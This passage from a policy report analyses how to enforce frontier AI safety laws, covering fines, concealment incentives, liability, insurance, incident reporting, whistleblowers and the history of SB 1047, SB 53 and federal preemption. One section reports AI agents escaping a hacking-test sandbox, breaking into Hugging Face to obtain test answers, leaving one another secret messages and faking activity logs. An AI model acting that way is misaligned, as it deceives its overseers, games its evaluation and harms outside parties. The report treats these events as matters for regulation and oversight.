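| 1 | 34.2 percent | 38.0 percent |
| 2 | 15.0 percent | 62.2 percent |
| 5 | 1.2 percent | 81.8 percent |
| 10 | 0.2 percent | 87.6 percent |

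At a penalty weight of 10, the error rate was about the same as if every company had been honest, although one in eight were still slightly dishonest. deVadoss proves that, under ordinary conditions, no finite penalty of this kind can produce complete honesty. A lie a tenth as large brings roughly a tenth of the benefit but only a hundredth of the penalty, so a small enough lie always brings more benefit than penalty. A regulator can still make the remaining lies too small to matter much.

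The penalties in the simulation scale with the value of the certificate, not with revenue. A fine of 3 percent of revenue could be more than enough to deter Halvering, whose AI business is a small part of the group, but far too small to deter a young laboratory that cannot sell anything without a certificate.

The numbers do not apply directly to real enforcement because all the data are synthetic, the simulated companies calculate their best lie perfectly, and the enforcer always sees the system's real tasks (p = 1). If the enforcer saw them only a quarter of the time, the weights would have to be four times as high. If it never saw them, it could not calculate the penalty.

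### Fines as a cost of business

In July 2019, Facebook's share price rose on the day newspapers reported its coming $5 billion fine from the FTC. Critics of fines see the rise as evidence that a rich company treats them as an expense, though investors may have been relieved that the FTC was not demanding bigger changes to the business. The critics' objection is even stronger against the small fixed caps in the state AI laws.

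A fine can even make a breach seem acceptable. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied Israeli daycare centers that introduced a small fine for late pickups. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. This evidence comes from parents, but a company's lawyers could also come to treat a modest fine as the price of an early release.

Daily fines that rise over time, or an order to withdraw the model until the review is complete, prevent the developer from simply paying a fine and continuing the breach.

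Bad publicity may add to a fine, depending on who gets hurt. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) found that companies punished for misstating their accounts lost about 7.5 times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. But Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules lost market value roughly equal to their legal costs, with no sign of extra damage. Investors avoid a company that has lied to them, but pollution mostly harms people who don't do business with the polluter. Most victims of a cyberattack or engineered disease would also have no dealings with the developer, so legislators shouldn't count on customers to punish it.

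### Larger fines and concealment

Suppose Ostrel could cut its chance of punishment from 25 to 10 percent by spending $200 million to hide a breach. With a $600 million fine, hiding it would save only $90 million in expected fines, so Ostrel wouldn't bother. With a $4 billion fine, it would save $600 million. Ostrel would then pay $200 million for the cover-up and expect $400 million in fines, so an early release worth $1 billion would be profitable again. Raising the fine without improving detection can therefore fail to deter a breach, because it makes hiding the breach worthwhile.

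A lower fine for companies that confess reduces their incentive to hide a breach. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) proposed that offenders who report themselves pay about what they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. If the fine were $5 billion, silence would cost Ostrel $1.25 billion on average. Confessing for a fixed penalty of $1.2 billion would be slightly cheaper, and Ostrel would still lose money on the breach.

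Competition authorities go further and waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess. Miller (2009) estimated that after the US improved its program in 1993, detection rose by about 60 percent and the formation of new cartels fell by a similar share. But a developer that hides a test result has no co-conspirators who might confess first, so a program for AI would have to rely more on employees. The law also needs a separate, heavier penalty for destroying evidence, because otherwise a developer already facing the maximum fine could do so without risking further punishment.

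### Limits on excessive fines

In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on grossly disproportional fines applies to states as well as the federal government. Indiana had seized Tyson Timbs's $42,000 Land Rover over a drug offense with a maximum fine of $10,000. The Court did not decide whether judges must consider what the offender can afford.

If ability to pay matters, which is still an open question, basing fines on a percentage of revenue makes a small company's fine easier to defend. But a large company can argue that its revenue has nothing to do with how serious its offense was. The Court wrote in *State Farm* that a defendant's wealth "cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional" award of punitive damages, though those fall under a different clause of the Constitution.

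Dividing a penalty by the chance of detection has better support. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld $186,000 in punitive damages for each of two motel guests bitten by bedbugs, on top of $5,000 each in compensatory damages. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that someone who gets caught half the time should pay twice as much. A prosecutor who wanted $4 billion from Ostrel would have a stronger case by showing a $1 billion gain and a one-in-four chance of detection than by citing $20 billion in revenue. A drafter could help by listing gain and chance of detection as factors in the statute.

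### Trade retaliation

Fines on foreign companies can start trade disputes. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries that fine American technology companies. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion that September over its advertising business, Trump threatened a trade investigation. The Commission had reportedly delayed the decision for several days because its trade commissioner was worried.

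Retaliation lowers p in the deterrence condition. If a developer expects its government to block half of foreign fines, a regulator must double its fine to have the same effect, and the larger fine makes retaliation more likely. Basing fines on worldwide revenue adds to the friction between governments because the fining government takes a share of sales made in other countries.

A government that fines its own companies avoids the dispute. Because most frontier developers are American, this is a good argument for enacting the main penalties in US law. An American fine on a foreign company such as Qelva could still provoke retaliation, but the US could defend the fine more easily if it treated American developers the same way.

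### Penalties that miss executives

Shareholders pay a company's fine, but executives decide whether to break the rule. Suppose an executive at Ostrel owns 0.1 percent of the company and will get a $20 million bonus for releasing a model on time. A $4 billion fine would reduce the value of the executive's shares by $4 million. If the chance of punishment is 25 percent, the executive would expect to lose $1 million and gain $20 million. A founder who owns 10 percent would expect to lose $100 million and would probably be more careful.

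The company itself could punish the executive, but Polinsky and Shavell noted in 1993 that it can do little more than fire someone, so state penalties may be necessary. An easy first step is to hold back part of each release bonus for several years and cancel that part if a court finds a breach.

Some regulators have fined executives personally. In 2022 China fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion, more than 4 percent of its revenue, for data violations. It also fined two executives 1 million yuan (about $150,000) each, an amount unlikely to worry the head of a large company. In 2023 a British bank regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration.

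Personal certification makes it harder for executives to say they did not know about violations. The FTC's 2019 order required Mark Zuckerberg to certify Facebook's compliance with its privacy program every quarter, and a false certification could lead to civil or criminal penalties. At a frontier developer, the person who approves a release could certify that the company has finished the required tests and disclosed the results.

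Prison is the one penalty that a company cannot take on for an executive. The July FRONTIER Act reserves it for willful defiance of an emergency order. Extending it to every violation could drive careful people out of safety jobs. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by hiding a data breach, and some security officers worried that they would be blamed for their superiors' decisions. Limiting criminal penalties to deliberate lies and cover-ups would reduce that risk.

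### Letting victims sue

A victim can sue without waiting for an official to act, which makes liability useful when a regulator is short of staff or friendly with the industry. The damages also go to the people who were hurt.

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, October 7, 2026) reports that Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, another bill in the U.S. Congress, would make developers liable for harm to businesses and consumers, restrict contract terms that limit their liability, and create a federal right to sue. A bipartisan group of senators wants to add criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

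A drafter's main choice is what the victim has to prove. Under negligence, a victim must show that the developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, calls this an impossible burden when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. It also objects that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot fix the underlying model.

The institute's model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would impose strict liability, so even a careful developer would pay for a catastrophe its model caused. A second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat models as products and let victims recover from any company in the supply chain. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for safeguards that no regulator has thought of, but it also makes them pay for harm that nobody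 could reasonably have prevented.

deVadoss offers a middle course in which each safety certificate has an expiry date. Operating a system after that date would break a duty that the company had itself put on file, and a victim could use the violation to prove negligence without investigating the company's choices.

Illinois has considered the opposite approach. SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, would protect developers from liability for critical harms if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill. The protection would reward publication, but a developer that was merely careless could publish its reports and owe victims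 nothing. OpenAI's federal framework in June instead relied on liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbor, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) considers the hardest part of the framework to pin down.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors did not mention lawsuits by victims in the November announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, but they called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. If the final text allows stronger state protections, a state could add strict liability.

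Liability has the same limit as a fine after a catastrophe, because victims cannot collect more than the developer has. To get around this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters. Suppose an Ostrel model escapes its controls and does $10 million of damage, but could as easily have shut down hospitals across the country. Ostrel would pay for the damage and for part of the risk it had created. The proposal would probably need new legislation, because the Supreme Court also suggested in *State Farm* that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, which would limit the punitive award in this example to less than $100 million.

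### Compulsory insurance

Insurance turns a possible future loss into an annual bill. If the law made Ostrel carry $20 billion of cover against an attack with a one-in-200 annual chance, the insurer would need to charge at least $100 million a year to break even. A safeguard that cut the chance to one in 2,000 would lower the break-even premium to $10 million. The $90 million annual saving would give Ostrel a reason to install the safeguard even if its managers never thought about catastrophes.

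In the United States, each nuclear plant's operator must buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. The pool gives each company a reason to care about the others' safety. A similar pool for frontier developers would have far fewer members, and one large disaster might bankrupt several of them.

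Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. To tell a one-in-200 risk from a one-in-2,000 risk, they would need much the same access to models and test results as an independent evaluator. Without it, they would charge careful and careless developers the same, so the premium would deter nobody. The law should forbid insurers from covering the fines, or Ostrel could pay a predictable premium instead of a $4 billion penalty.

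## Finding violations and bringing a case

A developer's chance of being fined depends on whether an outsider learns of the breach and can prove it. Corvane, the invented company that published a false test result and released a model against its own rule, would be hard to catch. Customers cannot see its test logs, and the false result looks like an accurate one. An accident might lead to an incident report, but that report might not reveal the lie. An employee or an outside tester would be more likely to expose it.

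### Reporting deadlines

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. New York's RAISE Act and the July FRONTIER Act both allow 72 hours. Deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice depend on severity, according to CSIS. They range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for some other serious harms.

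| Law or code | Time to report | Who can investigate |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 72 hours | IVOs at the largest developers; the US Attorney General by suing |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office |

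When a report is due can depend more on which event starts the clock than on the number of days allowed. Suppose Corvane's staff see on June 1 that a model has escaped from a test network, and its lawyers conclude on June 20 that this was a reportable incident. New York's 72 hours run from the company's determination, so that report is due on June 23. If California's 15 days run from the day staff saw the escape, its report is due on June 16. A drafter who wants early reports should start the clock when staff first have good reason to suspect an incident.

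### A breach that nobody clearly had to report

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a hacking test inside OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

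Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. A 72-hour deadline counted from July 16 would have expired on July 19, and a 15-day deadline on July 31. But probably no state law required a report.

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as an injury caused by a model that has escaped control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered the increased risk the hardest condition to meet, because the breach had injured nobody and done limited financial damage.

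On August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This was much better evidence of deception than the public had in July, and outsiders got it only because OpenAI gave the researchers access. Arnold and Llerena object to this order of events, in which a company must know a great deal about an incident before the law requires it to report anything.

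The July FRONTIER Act would require a report on any loss of control, even if it harmed nobody. This requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, but the bill should define loss of control to remove any doubt. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it.

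A broader duty would produce many more reports. OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. If five developers each had 80 such incidents a year, officials would have to read 400 reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple initial notice, then a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem or when officials ask for one. Less serious incidents could go into periodic summaries.

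### What an incident report contains

SB 53 requires only four things in an incident report, as listed in the legal database Counsel Stack: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company could provide all of this in a paragraph without telling officials how secure the sandbox had been, whether staff had missed earlier warnings, or how long the company took to notice the incident.

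The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state can share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Confidentiality makes companies more willing to give details, but it also means that a victim such as Hugging Face has no right to see a report about an attack on its own systems. A reporting law could require the developer to warn victims directly, on a shorter deadline than the one for officials.

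### Employees who come forward

Employees are the most likely source for a case like Corvane's, because several of them would know that the outside testers had found four in ten sessions dangerous. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

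The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A Corvane biologist who ran the sessions would qualify, but a salesperson who saw the real figure in an email probably would not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

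CSIS found that RAISE has no whistleblower protection. The July FRONTIER Act has none either, although the Great American AI Act draft protected whistleblowers across the whole industry and barred companies from making staff waive that protection. The omission is odd because the July bill sets up a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an incident. A Corvane employee could use it, but the bill would not stop Corvane from firing them for it.

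Restoring the June provision to the FRONTIER Act would cover staff in every state and have little downside. Defenders of the shorter text can point to other laws, but these leave gaps. California and New York already protect most employees who report illegal conduct to the authorities, but state protection varies, and a worker who reports a danger that breaks no law may have none. A 2016 federal law shields people from lawsuits over trade secrets they confidentially give to officials to report a suspected crime or violation, but it does not protect their jobs.

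Payments could also encourage employees to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. At 10 percent, an employee whose evidence led to a $600 million fine on Ostrel would get $60 million, which is more than enough to replace the income from a lost career. But an employee might let a violation continue in the hope of a bigger fine, so a law could reduce the payment for anyone who waited without a good reason.

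### Getting the documents

A tip is rarely enough to win a case, so investigators need the company's records. California's attorney general can issue a subpoena, an order to produce documents or testify, before filing a lawsuit. If the company refuses, a judge can enforce the order.

Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the November complaint, his office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If that is right, the subpoenas did not get the state the facts quickly, but they did put OpenAI under a legal duty to answer, which a judge can enforce.

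Investigators invited by a company have less power. METR and Redwood agreed to examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem, both of which a prosecutor would want to know.

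Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would receive incident reports but could not subpoena anyone. The US Attorney General could obtain documents by suing, but a judge would dismiss the case early if the government did not already have enough facts to make its claim plausible. At Corvane, the IVO has access to records, which partly makes up for this lack of information. Tessaly has no IVO, so officials would have to rely on what the company chose to tell them.

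Congress solved a similar problem in antitrust law in 1962 by letting the Justice Department demand documents from a company before suing it. A frontier AI law could copy that power and let companies ask a judge to narrow overly broad demands.

Officials can also investigate without a frontier AI law. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly about to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

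### Proving that a company broke its own rule

Suppose a Corvane employee has given California the test logs. The state would then have an easy case. To prove that Corvane breached its framework, it must show that the law covers Corvane, that the published framework contained the two-in-ten rule on May 1, that outside testers had counted four in ten, and that Corvane released the model anyway. The state has to show only that each of these is more likely true than not.

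The false report is slightly harder to prove as a violation. SB 53 excuses a statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, and the July FRONTIER text punishes only statements the company knew were false. An email in which a manager discussed the four-in-ten result before publication would settle the matter. Without one, Corvane could say that whoever wrote the report had not seen the result.

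Corvane could have avoided the first claim by writing a looser rule. If its framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards" against biological risks, the state would have had to argue about what was appropriate. SB 53 sets no particular standards for these frameworks, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Fining companies for breaking their own rules therefore gives them a reason to write loose ones.

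A dispute of this kind arose in February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's published framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against OpenAI's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

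OpenAI denied any violation, as Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported. The company said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the extra safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that OpenAI should have admitted the departure from its plan or changed the plan before the release.

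OpenAI's reading may be what the framework's writers intended, but outsiders could only go by the published text. When terms in an insurance policy are unclear, judges generally interpret them against the insurer that wrote them. A frontier AI law could apply the same rule to safety frameworks, which would give companies a reason to write them clearly.

Supporters of SB 53 can fairly answer that even a loose framework is public, so customers and legislators can see how little the developer has committed to. A large developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it visible when a company weakens its rules but does not prevent the company from doing so. Requiring minimum contents, such as a numerical limit for each dangerous skill and a minimum number of test sessions, would do more to limit such changes.

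### California's first case and first year

On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards, breaking its own internal policies and ignoring signs that agents had escaped. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

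The front page of the complaint cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state does not have to prove a catastrophic risk under either law. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so prosecutors could use it for a breach of SB 53. They have four years to bring an unfair competition case. SB 53 sets no time limit of its own, and California's general limit for penalties owed to the state is one year, so a claim under SB 53 itself might come too late if the breach was well hidden.

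The older route's weakness is its low penalties. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the state would have to prove at least 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum penalty for one. A nuisance claim can lead to an order to remove the danger, which may matter more to OpenAI than a fine, but it can take many years. A California county sued lead paint makers in 2000, and the case ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019.

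There is little public evidence that SB 53 is being enforced. Companies have published compliance documents, starting with Anthropic's in December 2025. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reports. Cal OES does not have to publish its first yearly summary of incidents until January 2027, and the summary will leave out companies' names. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether companies are obeying the law or officials are missing violations.

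The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) still considers mandatory transparency the right starting point in California, New York and Illinois, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues also treats SB 53 as a first step, meant to produce evidence for later laws. It lists basic questions that California has yet to settle, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach supports that recommendation, because SB 53 produced no evidence about it, even though it was the year's best-known incident.

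Enforcement also requires staff who can interpret test logs. Bonta has said his office is "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight, accountability and regulation program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. The program also deals with chatbots that harm children, so its staff have to divide their time between that work and frontier safety.

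### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission can fine a developer without suing it. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Office can demand documents and information, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

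These powers go further than those of any American state. Corvane would risk a fine just for refusing to let the Office evaluate its model, whereas California would first have to ask a judge to enforce a subpoena. But the Office cannot use these powers to search a developer's premises, as EU competition officials can, so it still depends on the company to hand over the right files.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to respond. The developer can then challenge any fine in the EU's courts. It is unclear whether the Office has used its new powers against a frontier developer, because it can request documents without announcing the requests. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

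American regulators would find it harder to impose fines this way. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that anyone facing a federal civil penalty for securities fraud has a right to a jury trial. A penalty for a false safety report would resemble one for securities fraud, so Congress has good reason to send such cases to court, as the FRONTIER Act does. The losing side could then appeal.

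### Forced disclosure and free speech

A developer might also argue that the duty to publish is unconstitutional, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts are most tolerant of rules that make a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells, under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*.

Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California show where that tolerance may end. In a case brought by X, the court held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. In a case brought by the trade group NetChoice, it held that the state probably could not make companies write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The reports in the second case were for officials, not the public, so keeping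 safety reports confidential might not protect a reporting requirement from being blocked.

Corvane could compare its risk assessment with the NetChoice reports, since both require a company to give an opinion about possible harm. California would answer that a frontier model's ability to help make a pathogen is a fact about a product, while the companies in the 2024 cases had to pass judgment on other people's speech. The state's argument is strong for test results but weaker for a statement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

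The nearest test so far is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025 to block what it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that the state was taking its property without compensation and also raised a free speech claim. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling was preliminary, and a developer with specific evidence of harm might do better.

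A disclosure law is easier to defend if it requires facts about the tests and their results instead of opinions. Corvane would have to publish "four in ten" without having to call its model dangerous. The law should also state that its other duties survive if a court strikes one down. The July FRONTIER Act has no such clause, so a successful challenge to its reporting duties could start a second dispute over whether the bill still displaced state reporting laws.

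## How lawmakers, companies and campaigners received the proposals

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. CSIS describes OpenAI as an open advocate of licensing that year. No bill yet set out what a developer would have to prove or how long a decision could take, so Altman was supporting a principle. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had opposed two California bills that required much less than a license.

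### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first of these proposals, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would also have required safety protocols before training, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The State Senate passed it 32–1 in May.

Wiener amended the bill in August in response to industry advice, removing a planned state division for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges. The amended bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe instead of giving "reasonable assurance" against it. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this. OpenAI remained opposed and argued that Congress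 should set such rules. Meta and Google also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported it.

AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for work on deep learning, opposed it. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Scott Peters, also opposed it. Critics called the bill's wording vague and expected it to strengthen the largest companies. Supporters replied that it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or expensive modifications of them.

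The amended bill passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it selected models by size, so it could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. It also ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, he argued. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing, but did not dispute the need for a law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes him agreeing with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

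Newsom's objection to regulating models based on their size is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 a year later. That law also selects models by training compute, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. Between the two bills, the duties changed far more than the choice of models, so they probably influenced his decision more than the veto message suggests.

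### What Wiener gave up to get SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group emphasized transparency and proposed third-party evaluations. Wiener based SB 53 on the report.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with an unreasonable risk | No release | The developer decides, within its own framework |
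| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Optional |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, for the most serious cases | $1 million |
| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None for frontier safety |

In July 2025 the Assembly committee chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan added a yearly audit requirement to the bill, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before final passage, so the law followed the working group's recommendations on publication but not on outside evaluation.

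The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed even the lighter bill, SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. The bill's sponsors included Encode and the Secure AI Project, which campaign for AI safety laws.

Skeptics argued that the evidence of catastrophic risk was too thin to justify regulation. In response, the committee cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, which warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities jumped. SB 53 was a compromise between these views because it required companies to produce some of the missing evidence.

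### New York cuts the fines

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after negotiating changes that included the 90 percent cut in maximum fines described earlier. The bill also lost its requirement to hire outside evaluators, after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

The bill's supporters kept its faster incident reporting and got a dedicated office within the state's financial regulator. New York's new maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, the same as California's. This suggests that the negotiators wanted similar laws in the two states and did not work out what fine would deter a large developer.

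Compulsory audits came up again the following year in Illinois. Legislators there could build on two enacted laws and add one duty, whereas Wiener had tried to introduce everything at once.

### Preemption as the price of federal duties

Developers mainly asked Congress to preempt state laws. They usually argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive and might conflict, but the three state frontier laws are so similar that most of the work of complying with one also counts toward the others.

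Most of federal preemption's value to a developer comes from blocking laws that states have not yet passed. Suppose Corvane, the invented laboratory with $8 billion in revenue, spends $5 million a year complying with California's law and another $300,000 adapting its documents for New York and Illinois. Replacing all three laws with an equivalent federal one would save it $300,000. If one large state instead required a 60-day wait before each release, a single delay could cost Corvane about $130 million, by the earlier estimate.

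One of the first attempts to override state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium that Republicans put into a budget bill in 2025. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says it would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". Obernolte supported it, but the industry was divided, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against it. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

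Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn with the yearly defense bill. The AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of 64 unions with nearly 15 million members, urged representatives to reject the attempt, and the text released in December did not include preemption. President Trump, who had demanded "one Federal Standard" in November, then signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put some federal funding at risk for states with laws the administration considered onerous.

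An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concludes that preempting state AI laws would need support from both parties. Democrats could therefore insist that companies accept federal regulation if they wanted Congress to stop the states from regulating them.

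### The June 2026 bargain

The Great American AI Act draft was the first serious attempt to exchange new requirements on AI developers for limits on state laws. Bullock writes that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April. Obernolte accepted compulsory frameworks, incident reports and outside audits, and in return Trahan accepted a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model.

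According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), both sides of the bargain would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed the law. The federal transparency and audit duties would have ended, and the states could have enforced their own rules again.

In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Trahan and Obernolte argue that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all 50, so people's protection should not depend on where they live. Bullock adds that no state has the staff to write detailed audit rules as well as the Commerce Department could. He cites xAI as an example of what state laws allow. He says it complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

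Opponents concentrated on preemption. More than 100 organizations, including unions, consumer groups and the Alliance for Secure AI, signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). They argued that the draft's distinction between developing and deploying a model would fail in practice. If a state forbids chatbots to help users build bioweapons, for example, the developer has to train the model to refuse, which is part of development. They warned that companies could therefore challenge almost any state AI law, and that an attorney general with a small budget might give up before a court ruled.

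Bullock agrees that the ban was too broad, though he considers the rest of the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could predict how judges would read it. He suggests one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would displace state rules on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reports only if it enacted its own rules on the same subjects. He thinks most AI safety advocates would accept that or stay neutral.

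### Who opposed the draft, and who supported which parts

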